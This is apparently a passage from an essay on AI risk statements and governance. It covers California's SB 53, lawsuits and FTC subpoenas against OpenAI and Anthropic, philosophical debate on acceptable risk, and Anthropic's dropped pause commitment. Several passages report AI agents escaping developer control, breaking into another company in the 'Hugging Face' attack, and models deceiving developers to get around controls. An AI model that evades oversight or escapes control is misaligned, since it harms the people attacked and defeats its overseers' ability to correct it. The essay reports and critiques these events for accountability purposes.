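California has already made some false statements about AI risk illegal. Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) forbids developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks.

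The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A false announcement that alignment is solved would probably count as a statement about this kind of risk.

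There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincere belief in something absurd isn't enough. OpenAI would struggle to show that "we have solved alignment" was reasonable after its chief scientist had written that no lab had solved it to a sufficient degree. An honest estimate of risk that turns out to be wrong, such as one Anthropic made before it knew about the January break-in, is much easier to defend.

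In this respect the law gives developers a reason to prefer risk language, but it may also give them a reason to say nothing. Commenters under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether a penalty for misleading statements would discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. One concluded that the penalty does more good than harm as long as companies have to say something detailed. The law does require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

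The penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation for a large developer, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A California Assembly analysis of the bill shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. With a 10% chance of exposure, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $100,000. The fine alone would matter little to a company that earns billions, though a company that repeated a lie might face several fines, and the bad publicity could cost it far more.

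A small penalty can still work if exposure is nearly certain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The law creates records an investigator could use. Large developers must send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and if they black out part of a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could compare what a company told the public with what it told the state.

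Critics doubt that this amounts to verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no mechanism for checking that companies keep their commitments, and doesn't oblige a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that it has found. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the new protections cover. They now apply to employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and leave out contractors. (Other employees can still use an older state law that protects people who report violations.)

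The duty to report incidents failed its first big test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the threshold. Most of the law's categories require somebody to have suffered harm, usually death or injury. The main exception covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents could therefore break into another company without anyone having to tell the state.

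In November 2026, a group of experts convened by the governor recommended changes that would mostly raise the chance of exposure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the announcement from the governor's office, says that the state would set standards, require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. If California adopts these proposals, someone other than the developer will check whether the standards are met, and premise 4 will be much weaker there.

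Older laws against deception apply too. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an anonymous source's account that the agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents. The agency could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. It hasn't accused either company of anything, and its general powers usually don't let it fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it mostly obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

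California's attorney general went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since.

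No court has ruled on these allegations. In the passages that set out its case, the state accuses OpenAI of overstating its layers of protection, not of claiming to have solved alignment. If the allegations are true, a developer can overclaim badly even when it claims only to manage risk.

The complaint also shows how hard it can be to expose an overclaim. It says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew of. Boone reports that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices. But confiscating profits alone doesn't deter a lie. In the example at the gate, a company that loses its gain of 100 when caught, and pays nothing more, still expects to make 90.

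Securities law carries the largest potential penalties. If a false statement in Anthropic's registration documents cut the value of the $81.3 billion of shares it sold by a tenth, buyers could sue for about $8 billion, some 8,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Now that the shares trade, investors can also sue over false statements elsewhere, such as in a risk report, but they have to show that the company lied or was reckless.

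A rating such as "very low" is an opinion, and the law gives opinions some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company needn't disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, and it might be able to omit one junior lawyer's doubts. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could probably call a risk "low" over one employee's objections, but the rating would be misleading if Anthropic hadn't assessed the risk at all.

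## Does admitting a risk justify imposing it?

A company can obey every law against misleading statements and still impose a risk it has no right to impose. Passengers who learn that their driver has had four drinks can get out of the car, but a cyclist he passes on the way home has no such choice. Most of the people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe are in the cyclist's position. They didn't build the model, may never use it, and nobody has asked whether they accept the risk.

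Some critics of risk language worry more about what companies do after stating a risk, which is usually to go ahead, than about whether they state it truthfully. In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about whether the person who measures a risk should also decide whether it is low enough, and their dispute closely fits the situation of AI developers.

### The vaccine and the ball bearings

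Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep ethics out of their work. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates this with a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. If tests on samples make it equally probable that each batch is good, a manufacturer might still sensibly sell the bearings and throw away the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine could paralyse a child.

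Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. A scientist who tests a batch of vaccine for live virus may not know how it will be used. A physician wants it for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys, and the physician needs to be surer than the vet that it is safe. If the scientist declares the batch safe, the standard of certainty will be wrong for at least one of them. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead give both the probability that it is safe and let each decide.

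Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a good dose is worth 1 to whoever receives it, and a contaminated dose costs a monkey 99 and a child 9,999. If *p* is the chance of contamination, the expected benefit is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × cost,

which is positive only if *p* is below 1/(1 + cost). That is 1 in 100 for the monkey and 1 in 10,000 for the child. If the scientist reports a chance of 1 in 1,000, the vet should go ahead and the physician should not, although they agree about all the facts.

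Calling the risk of catastrophe low is a report of the kind Jeffrey wanted, though a vague one, while calling it acceptable is a decision like the physician's. AI developers now make both. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company's own experts write the risk report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed.

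This matters because a company and the public don't have the same amount to lose. Suppose a company would gain 100 from a release and lose 1,000, which is everything it has, in a catastrophe. By Jeffrey's arithmetic, it should accept any risk below about 9%. If the public would gain 200 from the release and lose 1,000,000 in the catastrophe, it should refuse any risk above 0.02%. The company could honestly report a 1% risk, go ahead, and impose fifty times as much risk as the public should accept.

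Rudner argued, against proposals like Jeffrey's, that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 1,000 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 1 in 1,000, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he conceded that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view and might be fatal to it. More recently, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele has defended Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She argues that practical constraints on how they communicate their results force them to make such judgements.

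Anthropic's ratings illustrate her point. When an assessor has only a few words to choose from and the evidence falls near the border between two of them, the assessor has to ask which mistake would be worse. Anthropic did this in August when it chose "low" over "very low". So a company can't keep its values out of the rating entirely, but it could still let somebody else make the much larger decision of whether to go ahead.

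### Beyond the playground

In their October 2026 account of acceptable misalignment, Van Lier and colleagues argue that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice. A developer could try to build a robot that is a moral agent, but nobody knows how, and the robot might choose different values from ours. The developer could instead give the robot values to follow, but then someone needs the authority to choose them. A short list of values leaves a lot open to interpretation, and a long one may contain conflicts. People's values also change, and the developer might not manage to teach the robot all the exceptions and background assumptions that people take for granted.

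This argument is aimed at alignment with human values in general, and is much weaker against the narrower goal of doing what developers and users legitimately intend. A robot can tidy a kitchen as its owner wishes without anyone settling which values are right for humanity, and the owner can tell it if she changes her mind. Deciding which wishes are legitimate does bring back part of the problem. The difficulty of teaching exceptions also applies to the narrower goal, but van Lier and colleagues show only that the teaching might fail.

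Their conditions for accepting a risk don't depend on the impossibility claim. A town has to decide how much danger to allow in a playground whether or not a perfectly safe one is possible. They also say that misalignment doesn't become acceptable simply because it is inevitable. The remaining risk still has to be limited, publicly justified and open to reassessment.

To show that a risk is limited, a developer has to consider more than its probability and severity. Van Lier and colleagues also ask how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the harm would last, whether anyone could reverse it, what resources the system has, and whether several minor risks could add up to a serious one.

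For the second condition they draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi, who distinguishes a risk that people accept from one that is ethically acceptable. Acceptance is a matter of fact, and people may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Millions of people use chatbots, but very few have weighed the chance that a successor will cause a catastrophe. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares after reading that advanced AI might pose existential risks were better informed, but they accepted the risk in return for a share of the profits. To justify the risk ethically, a developer would have to say who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.

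Van Lier and colleagues would meet the third condition by introducing robots gradually, as a kind of social experiment that people can stop. The developer first explains what the robot can and can't do. Experts who know the intended workplace then judge whether the remaining risk there is acceptable, unacceptable, or potentially acceptable after changes. If changes are needed, the robot may go back to its developer. Approved robots go first to organisations such as hospitals and museums, and only later to private homes. If nobody can credibly limit the risk, the robot isn't used.

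They wrote this for robots and leave systems based on language models to future work. A hospital can keep a robot on one ward and switch it off, but a frontier model may reach millions of users within days of its launch, and may already be helping to build its successor before then. Its developer can hardly claim that the harm has credible limits if catastrophe is one of the outcomes it is assessing. The third condition looks easier to meet because Anthropic does revise its ratings, but revision is useful only if the people who were wrong survive the mistake and can still undo it.

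Nobody could strictly follow van Lier and colleagues' rule that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic harm acceptable. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Some probability of catastrophe must therefore be low enough to accept, and someone has to specify what it is.

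### What Anthropic stopped promising

When Anthropic gave up its promise of acceptable risk in February 2026, it also dropped the implied promise to stop if it couldn't keep the risk that low. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gives three reasons. The capability levels meant to trigger new protections had proved ambiguous, which left the company in the grey zone that Karnofsky describes. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. And one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that later models would need. For example, the research institute RAND has said that securing model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

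Anthropic acknowledges that it could have kept the promise by defining the future requirements to be easy to meet, but says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company said that this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

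Anthropic does still promise to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. The company admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither covers a close race against careless rivals, which is probably the most dangerous case of all. (The policy has kept changing. Anthropic had reached version 3.3 by 26 May.)

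Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter under Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that nearly every Anthropic employee he had discussed it with called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. (A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked, reasonably, where he had called it empty beforehand.)

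Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. GovAI notes that a footnote allowed the company to lower its protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards, and that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding. That comes close to what Saul calls negligent misleading. If the company was never going to stop alone, it became more honest when it dropped the promise. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but decided that being honest about constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that a company won't follow.

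They also argue that Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention if it had broken the old promise, while keeping it and pausing would have been a credible signal of danger that might have moved others to act. In their view, a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then explains why the company is continuing will not have the same effect.

Karnofsky asks people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. By that standard, the new policy describes Anthropic's intentions more accurately but gives the public less protection if the risk turns out to be high. Anthropic stated the risk more truthfully and also gave itself more freedom to impose it, which is what critics of risk language fear.

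### When a rival is just as dangerous

Companies other than Anthropic also take their competitors into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) looked at the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, indicated that they consider a model's marginal risk relative to competitors' models. A company that does this might relax its safeguards because a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

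OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it confirms what the rival has done, judges that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Even so, Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

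The reasoning makes most sense for misuse. A terrorist who wants to build a weapon needs only one model willing to help, so a second such model may add little danger. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because the terrorist may not know which model is most useful, may find it hard to switch, or may get further by using both.

For misalignment the reasoning mostly fails. Suppose each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control. The chance that at least one escapes is

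1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost exactly what it would add if the first didn't exist. The danger from a rival's model therefore barely reduces the danger added by one's own. Williams and colleagues also say that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code and strategies.

A company would also have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Companies struggle to work this out for their own models, and they have a financial reason to think well of their own safeguards and badly of their rivals'.

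### Twenty small risks

Williams and colleagues compare the industry to the proverbial frog in slowly heating water. Each company may reasonably judge that its own decision adds only a little risk, while the total keeps rising and nobody is responsible for watching it. The same thing can happen within one company that judges each release separately. If every release carries an independent chance *r* of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is

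1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Risk per release | 5 releases | 20 releases | 50 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 63.6% |

Several companies each release a few major models a year, so the industry could release twenty in a year or two. To keep the total risk from twenty releases below 1%, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.05%.

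The table treats the risks as independent, but they probably aren't. Suppose the entire 1% comes from the possibility that the industry's training methods have a fatal flaw, which would appear with the first release. Surviving that release would rule the flaw out, so the total risk for twenty releases would still be 1%. A shared cause therefore makes a series of releases less dangerous than the table suggests, although it also makes layered safeguards less effective.

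That is only partly reassuring, because companies release new models to do more than the old ones could, and each may bring dangers that its predecessors' good record can't rule out. The total risk from twenty releases at 1% each is somewhere between 1% and 18%, but twenty separate risk reports wouldn't include that total. A company that wants to call its conduct acceptable, and not just its latest model, should estimate the combined risk of all the models it plans to release.

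### How much risk is too much?

Häggström imagines a family in a taxi when a bridge starts to lift in front of them. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström thinks an AI company has even more reason to hold back, although its product is worth far more than five minutes. The company would be risking billions of lives rather than a few, nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds, and the company, unlike the driver, hasn't asked the people it would put at risk.

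He also gives an example of people who admitted a risk and then took it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They found this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the conclusion lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test went ahead. Häggström compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't yet replicate by itself and that the question needed more research. OpenAI also went ahead and released the model. Nothing terrible happened in either case, but that doesn't show that the people in charge knew enough to justify their decisions.

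The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction he would accept for continuing to develop AI, at 2%. He reasons that humanity faces plenty of other threats and that AI might save people from them. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. Häggström doesn't think these calculations settle the matter, because philosophers have long disputed how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He declines to name his own limit, but he puts current risk levels in double-digit percentages and says they are far above anything he would accept.

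Jeffrey discusses the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. He considered it far too cautious as a general policy, but thought it might be right in special conditions that nobody had yet managed to specify. The risk of human extinction seems an obvious candidate. But refusing to build AI also has a worst outcome, such as a pandemic that AI could have stopped, so even this rule doesn't clearly support the critics.

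Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the risk AI companies' leaders admit to with the risk society allows from nuclear reactors. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a guideline that the chance of a large radioactive release should be below one in a million for each year a reactor runs. Dario Amodei's lowest estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is 10%. Spread over twenty years, that is about 0.5% a year, or roughly 5,000 times the reactor guideline. A reactor accident would also kill far fewer people.

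The two figures aren't quite comparable. Amodei's is a personal judgement about AI in general, not the next Claude model, while reactor engineers calculate theirs from the measured failure rates of pumps and valves. But the lack of measurements is hardly a reason to allow more risk. A company that told a nuclear regulator it had no good way to calculate the danger would not get a licence.

In November 2026, two groups of critics cited AI companies' own warnings in campaigns against them. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares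 began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

Both groups take the companies' warnings seriously, and their main complaint is that the companies are carrying on anyway, not that they hid the danger. Anthropic could answer that its competitors are no safer, but that wouldn't refute the statement, since the safest company in an industry can still be unsafe. The lawsuit raises a more awkward problem for anyone who values candour. If courts treat a company's warnings as evidence against it, its lawyers will tell it to stop giving them, but if warnings count as a defence, any company could protect itself by admitting the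 risk.

### Would stopping make anyone safer?

The companies' best reply is that a careful developer who stops alone won't reduce the danger and may increase it. This can be true. Suppose a careful company's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carry 3%. If both continue, and the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4%. If the careful company stops and the rival's risk stays the same, the total falls to 3%. But the rival might hire the careful company's staff, win its customers and feel less pressure to behave well. If this raises the rival's risk above 4%, stopping has made things worse.

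So the argument depends on whether stopping would add more than one percentage point to the rival's risk. Nobody has measured that effect, and the company estimating it will earn a great deal of money if the estimate favors continuing. The careless rival can use the same argument, since it too can point to others who would carry on. If every company finds the argument convincing, they will all continue, even if each would prefer that they all stop.

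A company also has options besides carrying on and stopping alone. GovAI's researchers accept that the competitive problem is real, but argue that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. They add that the company could have made more promises that would put little burden on it, such as requiring its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability.

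Another reply is that people may need capable, aligned AI to defend themselves. Attackers already use AI to find weaknesses in software, and defenders with better models can find and repair those weaknesses first. This is a strong reason to give defenders good models, but a weaker reason to release them to everyone. The models also have to be reliable at security work, and all four of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during cybersecurity exercises.

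The reply also has to cover defence against misaligned AI, where premise 1 poses a problem for it. A developer who can't show that its own model is aligned can't be sure the model would help with that defence. The developer can still get some use from a model it doesn't fully trust, for example by having the model look for suspicious behaviour in other models and checking the findings. But it can't cite the benefits of an aligned defender as though it already had one.

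### Who else could set the level?

In medicine, a patient must agree to a risky procedure. Häggström explains why this rule doesn't transfer well to technologies that affect everyone. If each person could veto a project, hardly any large project would go ahead, but without a veto, some people will bear a risk they never agreed to. He thinks the answer is democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

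In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 public documents on safety from three AI companies. They found that the companies spread responsibility widely among themselves, their users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable. They also warn that the companies driving the spread of the technology are defining its limits.

Anthropic agrees that this isn't ideal. In its recommendations for the industry, it says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. Pachocki has likewise called for safety standards that all companies share. Under such a system, companies would estimate the risk and someone else would decide whether to accept it, much as Jeffrey proposed.

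The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define "systemic risk acceptance criteria". For each serious risk, a company has to set measurable tiers, based largely on what a model can do, and leave a margin for error. It may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise, it has to take measures such as withholding the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from sale. This ties the company's decision to a standard set in advance, but the company writes that standard itself. Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether the code allows companies to excuse a safety risk by pointing to competitors.

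A public body that wanted to set the acceptable level of risk itself would need more than a rating of "low" or "very low". It could ask each developer for a range of probabilities, state in advance the highest figure it would tolerate, and count all of a developer's releases against one total. Developers would probably object that their estimates are too rough for this, and they may well be right, but they already rely on those estimates when they decide on everyone's behalf.
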